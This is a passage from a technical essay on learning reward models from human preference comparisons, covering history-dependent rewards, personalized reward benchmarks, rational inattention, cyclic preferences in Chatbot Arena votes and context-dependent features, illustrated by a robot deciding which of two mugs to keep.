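| Tasks | Reward without memory | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
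| Running and hopping | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone did not reliably help. The LSTM reward, which uses the architecture of Early and colleagues, did worse on the robot arm than a reward with no memory. Kim and colleagues changed the network and added the weights at the same time, so we can't tell from these averages which change made the difference. There is clearer evidence that history mattered for a hopping robot, which learned to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. It failed with a memoryless reward because the reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned over.

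In the maze, the importance weights jumped when the ant turned towards the goal or fell on its back. The model fits these weights to choices without any data on where the judge looked, so they can't be read as a record of what the judge was looking at. The model's history also goes back only to the start of the clip, which would cover the robot picking up a mug but not the birthday when the grandmother gave it.

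Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the idea of importance weights from Preference Transformer but dropped its memory. They objected that Preference Transformer ties the reward to one architecture and that nobody had extended it to agents that learn while they act. They train a separate model to predict what will happen next, and treat the steps it relies on most as the important ones. They then divide each clip's predicted return among its steps in proportion to their importance, and train the rewards towards these shares. On two sets of simulated robot tasks, their agents recovered 20% and 15% more reward than the baselines, and in some cases needed only half as much feedback. But the reward again depends only on the present state and action, so the two mugs would get the same score. Their measure of importance would also miss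 the gift, because knowing who gave the owner a mug does little to help predict where the mug will be a moment later.

### Reward models that read a person's past

The work described so far used small networks and simulated robots. Since 2025, researchers have also given language models a written record of a person's past and used them to judge answers on that person's behalf. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), the record is a persona, or description of the user, drawn from long-term conversations. If a user has tended to favour answers with statistics and concrete evidence, the reward model scores such answers higher, and the chatbot trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of several candidates. In *P-GenRM* (2026), the reward model first uses a sample of the user's past interactions and any stated criteria to write a description of what the user wants in the present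 context. It then turns that description into a weighted list of criteria and scores the answers against the list. In both designs, the text plays the role of h, and the language model supplies the update rule, so nobody has to specify one.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested how well reward models pick the answer that suits a particular user. For each of 2,830 questions, they generated one answer that met the user's personal criteria and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on those criteria. They found both kinds good in general, though the rejected answers were slightly weaker. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, which had also written the answers, scored at most 75.94% in any of three subject areas, where guessing would give 50%. The models in this main comparison did not see the user's history, so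 the figure measures how well judgments of general quality predict which answer suits an individual.

When Ma and colleagues added the user's past questions to the prompt, accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when they first trained another model to turn the history into a list of likely criteria. Ordinary reward models are not trained on such histories and do not use them well. The result supports the claim that a useful state is a summary of the past, and suggests that a summariser has to be built for the purpose.

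A summary of a person's history also has to be updated when the person changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in almost the same terms as the hidden-state model. The user's reward for an answer depends on the history only through a current state, which life events update. One simulated user likes Socratic discussion until she becomes a chief executive, after which she wants direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but never says that her preference has changed. The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with about six months of conversation. For each question, a model must choose among five answers. If the preference has changed, one of the wrong answers fits the old preference.

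Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8% of its answers correct. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing, which was possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, some of them also among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the history. When models erred on a changed preference, they chose the outdated answer 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Outdated preferences were therefore a consistent but fairly small source of error in this test, and the models also had trouble with stable preferences.

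Two newer models also missed many of the changes. On 200 of the questions, with the full history, GPT-6 Astra scored 28.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. They did no better when given only the relevant conversations, scoring 27.0% and 58.0%. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points. People found the inference easier. Given the old preference and the conversation about the life event, a majority of three annotators picked the intended new preference on 52 of 60 questions.

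Search and memory tools did not solve the problem either. A standard keyword search reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences from 52.1% to 42.2%. It found the conversation about the life event less often than a random draw would, because a conversation about a new job shares few words with a question about styles of discussion. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did worse when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations than when they read the conversations themselves. A search for "white mug" would likewise miss the evening when the owner mentioned a funeral.

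Li and colleagues also measured how often real people's preferences change. Over 13 weeks, 160 people rated six preferences related to an event they had planned, once beforehand and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change may be ordinary fluctuation in how people fill in surveys, but an assistant that never updates the preferences it stores will often be out of date.

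### The mug with its history attached

The simplest way to record the grandmother's gift in the robot's state is a marker that equals 1 for that object and 0 for everything else. With a weight of ln 9, or about 2.2, the marker reproduces the owner's choices. But like any label for a single object, it doesn't apply to the next heirloom, so the model gives the owner a 50% chance of choosing that one.

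A relational feature works better, such as one that equals 1 if an object was a gift from someone who has since died. The robot can maintain it with an update rule of the kind Early and colleagues describe. When somebody gives the owner an object, the robot records the giver, and when a giver dies, it changes the feature from 0 to 1 for everything they gave. The mug's reward then goes up when its giver dies, even though the mug itself hasn't changed. If the robot sees a guest hang the mugs on the wrong hooks, it keeps each record with the right mug.

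The same rule overvalues the vase that an uncle gave the owner, who disliked both the uncle and the vase. One remedy is to multiply the feature by how close the owner was to the giver. The table shows the predicted chance that the owner would keep each object rather than an identical copy with no history, if closeness is 1 for the grandmother and 0.1 for the uncle.

| What the robot adds to the state | Grandmother's mug | Grandmother's teapot | Uncle's vase |
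|---|---|---|---|
| Marker for this mug | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Gift from someone who has died | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The same, multiplied by closeness | 90% | 90% | 55% |

All three versions fit the owner's choices between the mugs equally well, because those choices determine only the total extra worth of the grandmother's mug, 2.2. Choices between more varied objects would help separate the versions. If the owner keeps a scarf from a living friend over an identical scarf 75% of the time, the log-odds are 1.1. If the two relationships are also equally close, being a gift accounts for half of the mug's extra worth and the grandmother's death for the other half. But the robot needs information about who gave what, who has died and who was close to whom, and it can't get that from choices between mugs.

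### The years before the first record

The most serious difficulty for the first view is that the robot's record begins partway through a person's life. In the tasks of Early and colleagues, every episode starts without a key or with an empty charge, and the model resets its memory to the same h₀. But suppose the owner received the mug from the grandmother at twenty-five and bought the robot at forty-five. Every trajectory the robot records contains two white mugs on two hooks, and none contains the gift. If the robot learns h₀ from this owner alone, h₀ can encode a preference for whatever hangs on the left hook, and so act as a marker. If it learns one h₀ from many households, h₀ is an average over those households, and the model again assigns the two mugs the same value.

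The newer benchmarks mostly avoid the difficulty. In *HorizonBench*, the user has expressed every tested preference somewhere in the conversations the model receives. A model can still fail to find the relevant parts of those conversations or to draw the right conclusion from them.

One reply is to start recording earlier and keep the records longer. This helps with the scarf a friend will give the owner next winter, but not with the mug. A more promising reply is to let the starting state vary by person and estimate it from what each person says and does, as persona-based reward models already do for styles of answer. The owner can tell the robot about the mug, and the robot may also infer something from the fact that the mug never leaves the top shelf.

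A bolder reply is that the missing years do not matter, because whatever is still relevant about them is present in the person now. This reply comes up in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about learning a utility function that may depend on history. The post generously assumes that researchers could place someone in any simulated environment with fake memories. A reader objects that people with different life experiences would have different values, so the results would not add up to one utility function. The post's author suggests starting from the person as they are today and treating all their experiences so far as part of the initial state. This suggestion fits Lovett and Riedener's account, on which the past matters only through what remains of it, but not Fletcher's definition. Even on Lovett and Riedener's account, the robot still has to find out what the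 initial state contains.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) proposes what this added history might contain. Reinforcement learning distinguishes reward, which an agent receives now, from value, which is the reward it can expect later from a situation. Sotala suggests that the brain stores its estimates of value as feeling. People form concepts that group situations in which they have found reward, and each concept carries a positive or negative emotional tone that varies with context. The tone also spreads to related situations. Someone who has been attacked on a street may feel afraid at the thought of walking there, and a person who fears snakes may come to dread the zoo, and eventually any invitation that could lead to a zoo visit.

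On this reading, h is a map of a person's concepts with a feeling attached to each. Affection for the grandmother has spread to her mug, and would spread more readily to her teapot than to an identical mug from a supermarket, so the map generalises roughly as a relational feature does. Sotala also expects some things to stay valuable after the original source of reward is gone, as the mug has. Because the map is in the owner's head today, a learner could in principle draw it up without a record of the last twenty years. Sotala proposes that the learner first identify what a person finds rewarding, then map their concepts and feelings, and use the map to rank outcomes.

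Sotala admits that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires. Context also poses a difficulty. A rat short of salt begins to want and like a salty taste it normally avoids, and Sotala treats such shifts as evidence that feelings store value, because a good estimate of value should change with the animal's needs. But the owner of a keepsake mug feels little about it when late for a train, and a robot that judged the mug's value by those feelings would let it go. The map would have to separate passing moods from lasting attitudes, and Sotala does not explain how.

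A person's feelings can also fail to reflect the facts. Someone might learn at forty that the mug they use every day was their grandmother's. Until then, their map doesn't include her, and a robot that relied on it would treat the mug as ordinary crockery. A robot with the family's records could have kept the mug safe from the start.

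## Second view: limited attention distorts reports of a stable value

On the second view, people have a settled evaluation of each option, and attention affects only how well a particular choice reflects it. Suppose the mug's owner is late for a train and tells the robot to keep whichever mug is nearer. The first view cannot explain this choice, because the robot may already have the grandmother in its records and the owner's history with the mug is the same as it was the day before. On the second view, the owner's evaluation of the mug hasn't changed either, but the hurried choice reflects it poorly. A learner should therefore infer the value from people's choices while allowing for the fact that some choices reflect it better than others.

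The robot still needs the record of the gift to tell the two mugs apart. The second view adds an explanation of the tenth choice, which a standard learner treats as random error.

### Modelling a bias instead of reading it as a preference

In an early form of this view, Evans and colleagues gave the learner an explicit model of the kinds of mistakes people make. In their model, a reward that is d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts for only $55. But they prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because the two count for about $3.44 and $3.23. When the thirtieth day comes, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

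The agents in the model walk around a small grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. A naive agent does not foresee that it will change its mind, so it sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut store, and goes in. A sophisticated agent expects that it would give in, so it takes a longer route that avoids the store. The learner uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discount rates and random error are, given the paths it has seen.

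In one test, the agent eats at the donut store twice and at the café once, after taking a longer route. A learner that doesn't model temptation infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' learner assigns a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café, because the detour makes sense for someone avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% (±7 percentage points) also inferred a preference for the café. This is too close to an even split to show that the café is the right answer, but it suggests that people don't simply count visits.

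The same path can have several explanations. If the route passes a closed noodle shop, the agent may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. The learner can use only the explanations its designers included, and Evans and colleagues included temptation and false belief. To handle the owner who is late for a train, it would also need a model of when people look closely.

### The cost of looking closely

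Economists model limited attention with the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced in 2003. The theory assumes that people can't process all the information available to them but can choose what to look into and how closely (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, *Rational Inattention*, 2021). An employer, for example, decides how long to interview each candidate and what to ask. Looking closely has a cost, which economists usually model as a constant λ times the expected reduction in the person's uncertainty.

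Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how people would choose if they balanced this cost against the benefit of choosing well. Their choices are partly random. For two options with payoffs v₁ and v₀,

log-odds of choosing option 1 = (α₁ − α₀)/λ + (v₁ − v₀)/λ

The last term is the true difference in payoff divided by λ, the difficulty of getting information. The weights α₁ and α₀ reflect how good the options looked before the person investigated. If the options looked equally good, the weights cancel and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, with every reward divided by λ. As information becomes harder to get, choices depend less on the true payoffs and more on first impressions. Higher stakes make people look more closely. An owner has good reason to check the hooks if they suspect that a keepsake is at risk, but none if they think both mugs came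 from the supermarket.

The exact formula depends on measuring uncertainty by Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that rational inattention can also lead to other standard models of choice if the cost of information takes a different form.

Researchers have also built the theory into inverse reinforcement learning. In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019), the analyst first tests whether groups of YouTube users behave as the theory predicts, then estimates their utility function and cost of information. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) states the test as a set of linear inequalities that have a solution exactly when the agent's actions are consistent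 with the theory. Solving them gives a set of possible utilities and costs rather than a single estimate.

A learner that allows for inattention may be able to infer little about people's preferences. If people may have noticed only the option they chose, their choice is no evidence that they prefer it to the alternatives. In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2022) applied economists' standard model of limited attention to experimental data and could recover no preferences for 63% of the subjects. When they assumed that everyone had compared at least two options, they recovered some preferences for every subject, but only a third as many in total as they would have by assuming full attention.

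### Close comparisons and hidden ones

Xing adapts the formula to the comparisons that train reward models:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = η + β × (R₁ − R₀)

R is the deliberative reward, the evaluation a person would give after taking in all the relevant information under the intended criterion. The nonnegative attention multiplier β sets how strongly a real difference in value affects the choice. The default term η is a push toward one option that comes from order, format or salience and does not depend on the difference in value. Both β and η can vary between comparisons. Xing presents the formula as a simplified model motivated by rational inattention, not as a strict consequence of the theory.

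The formula can account for the owner's ten choices. Suppose the gift's deliberative reward is 4 higher than its twin's. On the nine unhurried days, the multiplier is 1 and there is no default, so the owner keeps the gift with 98% probability. On the day of the train, the multiplier falls to 0.15 and the twin is nearer, which gives a default of −2. The log-odds are then 0.6 − 2 = −1.4, so the probability falls to 20%. Over the ten days, the owner should keep the gift about nine times. A Bradley–Terry learner whose records show which mug the owner chose each day, but not which day was hurried, would infer a reward difference of 2.2 instead of 4.

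The model also separates two reasons a comparison can come out nearly even. The options may be close in value, or the difference may be large but hard to see. People choose the better option 55% of the time when the difference is 0.2 and the multiplier is 1, and also when the difference is 4 and the multiplier is 0.05. A Bradley–Terry learner infers a difference of 0.2 in both cases. Xing is most concerned about the hidden differences, for example when a chatbot's answer is fluent but subtly misleading, or a plan looks helpful but carries a long-run risk. Keepsakes have the same problem, because what makes them valuable isn't visible.

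Collecting more choices is an inefficient way to deal with a hidden difference. Suppose a learner knows the size of the difference and the multiplier, and only has to identify the better option with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, it needs at least 82 choices in either case. If people could see the hidden difference clearly, so that its multiplier rose to 1, the bound would fall to a single choice. The close pair already has a multiplier of 1, but a mistake about which of its options is better does little harm.

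Labeling errors on comparisons that look close can greatly distort what a reward model learns. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on a standard set of human preference labels after reversing 30% of them. The smaller of two models changed its preference on 40% of pairs when the reversed labels came from the pairs with the smallest score differences, and on 23% when they came from the pairs with the largest. Inattention usually weakens a label instead of reversing it, so its effects should be milder.

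### When no single score fits

A varying multiplier can also make the choices inconsistent with any reward function. In the earlier example with the blue mug, the log-odds are 1.1 for the gift over the blue mug, 1.1 for the blue mug over the twin, and 2.2 for the gift over the twin. From gift to blue mug to twin and back to gift, they add up to 1.1 + 1.1 − 2.2 = 0. The sum must be zero if each mug has a single score, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

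Xing also proves the converse. If the log-odds add up to zero around every circle of comparisons, some set of scores reproduces them exactly. Adding up the log-odds along a chain of comparisons from an item to a fixed reference item gives that item's score, and every such chain gives the same answer.

This condition still holds if inattention affects all comparisons equally, because halving every log-odds still gives a sum of zero. But suppose the owner has trouble telling the two white mugs apart, so that the multiplier for this pair alone falls to a tenth. Its log-odds fall from 2.2 to 0.22, the sum becomes 1.98, and no set of scores fits.

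A sum of zero does not prove that the scores are right, either. Suppose people favor answers in a familiar format, and the size of this bias in each comparison is the difference between fixed amounts for the two answers. A Bradley–Terry model can then fit their choices perfectly by including a bonus for the format in each answer's reward.

Developers can fit a Bradley–Terry model even when the condition fails, but the fitted model can rank the best option second. In Xing's example, items A, B and C have deliberative rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no default terms, and people compare each pair equally often. The multipliers are ε for A and B, ε/2 for A and C, and 5ε for B and C, for a small positive ε. Multiplying each by the difference in deliberative reward gives log-odds of ε, ε and 5ε, so a majority prefers the better item in every pair. Going from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds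 add up to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε rather than 0, so no set of scores fits exactly.

The best fit makes each item's predicted number of wins equal its observed number. For small log-odds, the probability of winning is approximately one half plus a quarter of the log-odds, so it is enough to match each item's total log-odds. Only differences between scores matter, so let the scores of A, B and C be x, y and 0. A's predicted log-odds are x − y against B and x against C, and its observed log-odds are ε and ε. B's predicted log-odds are y − x against A and y against C, and its observed log-odds are −ε and 5ε. This gives two equations:

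2x − y = 2ε

2y − x = 4ε

The solution is x = 8/3 ε and y = 10/3 ε. The fitted model therefore ranks B above A, although A is better and most people chose A over B.

| Pair | True difference | Attention multiplier | Observed log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2/3 ε |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8/3 ε |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10/3 ε |

The reversal happens because B's advantage over C is easy to see, while both of A's advantages are hard to see. It occurs even at ε = 0.4, where A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so B comes first on the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified.

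More choices of the same kind would only make the learner more certain of the wrong ranking. Removing the comparisons of A with C would help, because the fitted scores would then be 6ε, 5ε and 0, which is the right order. The ranking therefore depends on which pairs people compare. A more flexible model would not solve the problem by itself, because choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults, as Xing shows.

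### Votes on chatbots

Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The full dataset has 57,477 comparisons of 64 models. Xing dropped ties and kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes, then took the largest group of models that those pairs connected. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

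The observed log-odds are the sum of a part that some set of scores reproduces and a cyclic part that no scores can reproduce. Xing measures the cyclic part by its share of the total squared log-odds, giving more weight to pairs with more votes. This share is 31% in the three-item example and was 4.2% in the Arena votes.

Random variation in votes produces some cycles even when a single score per model is correct. To estimate how many, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from it, and measured the cyclic share of each. The average was 2.5%, and 95% of the simulated shares were below 3.5%. A share as large as the observed 4.2% would be rare if a single score per model were correct (p = 0.008).

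The excess is statistically clear but small. The best set of scores loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and Xing roughly estimates that 0.0013 bits remain after allowing for random variation. For comparison, a fair coin toss carries one bit. A single score therefore loses little information when the goal is to rank chatbots overall.

The result also depends on how one treats ties, which made up 31% of comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, the evidence on the same pairs weakens to p = 0.06, and it is no longer significant when pairs with few votes are also included. Xing suggests the ties dilute the evidence because they carry little information. But voters who can't see a difference will often call a tie, so dropping ties may remove many of the comparisons the theory is about.

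Even a clear excess would not show that attention caused it, because the votes combine many people and prompts. If one model writes better code and another better prose, and different pairs of models receive different mixes of prompts, the combined votes can be cyclic even if everyone paid full attention. The analysis also covers only the pairs the website chose to compare. Xing therefore describes the result as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it.

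### Is there a stable value to report?

This approach assumes that people have an evaluation that limited attention distorts. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) challenge this assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise behavioural economists such as Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who judge people's welfare by what those people would choose with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues argue that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has given a psychological account of how the inner agent reasons.

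In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug and then said at what price they would sell it. Both groups could go home with either the mug or money. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Owning a mug for a few minutes hardly seems a good reason to value it twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether the choosers' figure is too low or the sellers' too high.

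Removing every limit on attention might not reveal a stable value. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe but has unlimited attention, knowledge, reasoning ability and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much pleasure the cake would give. If these facts don't settle which is better overall, SuperReasoner makes no error of reasoning by taking whatever is at the front, as Joe does. Xing's model could represent this as a value difference of zero plus a default term. But a difference of zero means that the options are equally good, so making the fruit slightly better should lead SuperReasoner to choose it, and SuperReasoner might still be undecided.

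Ratings from people who label data for chatbots provide similar evidence. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of ratings that the same person gave to identical or nearly identical exchanges on a 100-point scale. In about 20% of the pairs, the ratings differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 of these inconsistencies, all involving identical exchanges. They judged that in 25 the content gave no basis for a preference, and that in 14 people had constructed a preference on the spot.

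Ghafouri and colleagues reject the suggestion that people who answered inconsistently were just careless, saying that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary systematically with wording and content. However, passing an attention check requires much less than taking in everything relevant. In another dataset, one person read two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor and rated the harm of one at 100 and the other at 0. Ghafouri and colleagues count this as a constructed preference, but it looks more like a stable value reported inaccurately. The technical wording may have obscured the danger, and anyone who understood both descriptions would rate both as dangerous.

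In an experiment by Wu, fifty people compared pairs of chatbot answers and explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to report the switch 91% of the time, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. Wu concludes that people construct their preferences while answering. But someone with a settled view of two answers could also miss a switch, especially when skimming unfamiliar text. The experiment shows that people monitor their own choices poorly, as we would expect under the second view.

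The best reply to the objection as a whole is that deliberative reward need not already exist in a person's head. Xing defines it as the evaluation that the principal (whoever the learner is supposed to serve) wants the judge to apply after taking in all the relevant information. An examiner who skims an essay may give it the wrong mark, and the marking scheme can determine the right mark even if the examiner never had it in mind. The model therefore needs only a criterion and enough facts to determine the answer. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are like this, such as when households make a mistake by their own standards by failing to find the cheapest of several tariffs for identical energy.

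The owner of a keepsake has to supply the criterion for judging its value, so whether they have a settled evaluation of it is partly an empirical question. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference: it is stable over time, stays the same when the question is reworded, predicts what people do, and fits with their related attitudes. The mug's owner does well on these tests. On unhurried days they nearly always keep the gift, and if they also store it on a high shelf and treasure the grandmother's letters, the robot has good reason to discount the choice they made on the way to the station. Whether careful reflection should always overrule a quick reaction is a separate question.

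The reply works less well when the criterion is unclear. In Ghafouri and colleagues' data, one person rated a chatbot's neutral answer to the question of whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer was both balanced and evasive. A perfectly attentive reader would notice both qualities but would still have to decide how much each should count.

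## Third view: context changes how much each feature counts

How much a quality should count often depends on the occasion. For example, balance improves an encyclopedia article but gets in the way in an answer to someone who has one minute to decide. On the third view, a person's underlying preferences stay the same, while the context changes which features matter and how much. Each feature gets its own adjustment, whereas Xing's attention multiplier scales the whole difference between two options. These adjustments need not be errors, since it makes sense, for instance, to stop worrying about a stove when it is cold.

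### Choosing by the properties that matter

Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, give a general theory of such choices. Every option has many properties, and a person considers only a few of them. Someone buying yoghurt may look at whether it is low-fat and fruit-flavoured, and ignore whether the producer is sustainable. Dietrich and List call the properties that count in a given context "motivationally salient". Their theory attributes two things to a person: a function M, which gives the set M(K) of salient properties in each context K, and a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. The person sees each option x only through its salient properties,

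x as seen in K = (properties of x in K) ∩ M(K)

and chooses the option whose remaining bundle ranks highest. To stop modellers from inventing changes of motivation, Dietrich and List require M to be the same in any two contexts that have the same context properties. Anyone who claims that the mug's owner cared about different things on two mornings must point to some difference between the mornings.

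Context can enter this theory in two ways. It can change what motivates the person, which Dietrich and List call context-variance. The person can also care about the context itself, or about how an option relates to it, which they call context-relatedness. They illustrate this with four guests choosing from a fruit basket. Taking a fruit is polite if it is not the last of its kind, so whether it is polite to take a small apple depends on what other fruit is in the basket. Pauline always puts politeness first and size second. William does the same until somebody adds a chocolate-covered pear, whose smell makes him forget about politeness.

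| Guest | What counts without chocolate | What counts with chocolate | Context-variant | Context-related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Size | No | No |
| Pauline | Politeness, then size | Politeness, then size | No | Yes |
| Coco | Nothing | Size | Yes | No |
| William | Politeness, then size | Size | Yes | Yes |

Dietrich and List associate context-variance with lapses such as William's, and context-relatedness with more sophisticated behaviour such as following a norm, though they allow exceptions to both. The owner who is late for a train could fit either description. Perhaps the owner, in a hurry, doesn't think of the grandmother and considers only which mug is nearer. Or perhaps the owner always cares about both the gift and the time it takes to reach it, and time matters more that morning.

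The owner's choices can't show which description is right. Dietrich and List prove that for every explanation in which motivation varies with context, another with constant motivation predicts exactly the same choices. For example, Coco seems to start caring about size when he smells chocolate. But he could instead always care about both size and the presence of chocolate, and rank bigger fruit higher only in bundles that include chocolate. The general proof works the same way, by moving the context into the list of things the person cares about. That list can be long and psychologically implausible, so Dietrich and List suggest preferring simpler explanations and using evidence other than choices, such as what people say about their reasons. They also point out that explanations that agree about past choices can make different predictions about new contexts.

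The hot stove example is ambiguous in the same way. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues describe the heat as changing how much distance matters, while the wish for safety stays constant. But the person could equally be described as always caring about one relation, closeness to something hot. Both descriptions fit the same choices, so the best argument for the third view is practical, namely that a learner that separates constant preferences from changing importance may need less data.

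### Comparing items on the features that stand out

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, built an earlier statistical version of this idea into the Bradley–Terry model. The context in their model is the other item in the pair. People compare two items only on the features that stand out between them, so

log-odds of choosing i over j = sum of wₖ × (fₖ(i) − fₖ(j)) over the salient features k

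A selection rule determines which features are salient. Bower and Balzano select the t features on which the two items differ most. If t equals the total number of features, the model reduces to the standard one. They assume that a person who ranked all the items at once would use every feature, and they want to recover this complete ranking.

Suppose three jugs have the following feature values, every weight is 1, and only the single most different feature counts in each comparison.

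| Jug | Glaze | Handle | Capacity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

A beats B on glaze, B beats C on its handle, and C beats A on capacity, with log-odds of 3, 3 and 4. No single score per jug can reproduce these log-odds, because they add up to 10 around the cycle and differences between fixed scores would add up to 0. A learner that scored each jug separately would rate the three almost equally, since each wins about one of its two comparisons. If the learner is given the selection rule, it can divide each log-odds by the difference on the salient feature, which gives a weight of 1 for every feature, and recover the full ranking of C, B, A.

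Bower and Balzano tested the model on judgements of how compact US legislative districts look. People chose district A over district B every time and B over C 67% of the time, but A over C only 70% of the time. If each district had a single score, people should choose A over C at least as reliably as A over B. They trained the model on 5,150 comparisons and checked its ranking against those of people who had ordered several districts at once. Its ranking was closer to people's than that of the standard feature-based model on six of seven test sets, with scores such as 0.48 against 0.20, where 1 means identical order. On comparisons of shoes, the two models were about equally accurate, so selective comparison seems to matter more for some judgements than for others.

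This model is closer to the second view in one respect, since it treats ignoring a feature as a distortion of the true ranking. Its rule for choosing features also suits keepsakes poorly. If the robot's records include who gave each mug, the giver is the only feature that differs between the gift and its twin, so the rule selects it. But the gift and the blue mug also differ in colour and size, and a rule that kept only the largest measured differences might ignore that the gift came from the grandmother. Bower and Balzano also give their learner the selection rule in advance and leave learning it from data to future work.

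### Rewards that depend on the context

A robot's context includes more than the alternative option. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, learn a mapping from contexts to rewards by watching an expert act in several contexts, so that an agent can act well in a context it has never seen. One of their tests used records of physicians treating patients with sepsis. Zhao and Liang (2022), in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, let a driver's whole reward depend on the context of the trip, such as its destination, the time of day and the weather. They point out that with a simple weighted sum, a designer would have to add a separate term for every combination, such as rain with narrow roads, and the number of terms can grow exponentially. They use neural networks instead, which predicted drivers'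 choices on taxi routes in Shanghai better than conventional models did.

The learner may also have to work out which context it is in. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) uses Bayes' rule to infer the context of each state from a few expert demonstrations. It assumes the learner already knows which rewards go with which context.

A reward function that depends on context as a whole can represent almost any pattern, but it doesn't distinguish a change in how much a feature matters from a change in what the person wants. If someone who used to favour speed starts to favour safety, the learner may have to relearn that hot stoves are dangerous.

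### Calibrated features

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues separate the two by adding a step between the features and the reward. The learner starts from a base feature φ, a number between 0 and 1 such as the robot arm's distance from the stove. A small neural network then takes this number together with the whole state s, and outputs a calibrated value φ′, also between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the calibrated values:

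r(s) = θ₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + … + θₘφ′ₘ(φₘ(s), s)

The weights θ express how the person trades one concern against another, and they don't depend on the context. The networks model all of the context's effects.

For one of the simulated users, the calibrated value of the distance φ depends on the stove heat c, which ranges from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The value is 1 when the stove is off. Otherwise it is (φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3, limited to the range 0 to 1. Halfway to the greatest distance, where φ = 0.5, the same arm position has a value of 1 (perfectly acceptable) with the stove off, 0.53 at a fifth of full heat, and 0 (as bad as possible) at full heat.

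To train these networks, the robot asks about one feature at a time. It shows a person two states and asks in which one the robot better respects, say, the distance from the stove. The person picks one or says they are equal. If the stove is off in both states, the right answer is "equal" no matter how near the arm is, which teaches the network that distance doesn't matter there. The learner fits the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula, using calibrated values in place of rewards. Nobody has to specify which parts of the state make up the context. After learning the calibrated features, the learner uses ordinary comparisons between states to determine their weights.

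Single-feature questions help because an ordinary comparison can vary several features at once. If someone prefers a state where the arm is near the stove and far from the laptop, the stove may be cold, or the person may care more about the laptop. Asking only about distance from the stove rules out the second explanation.

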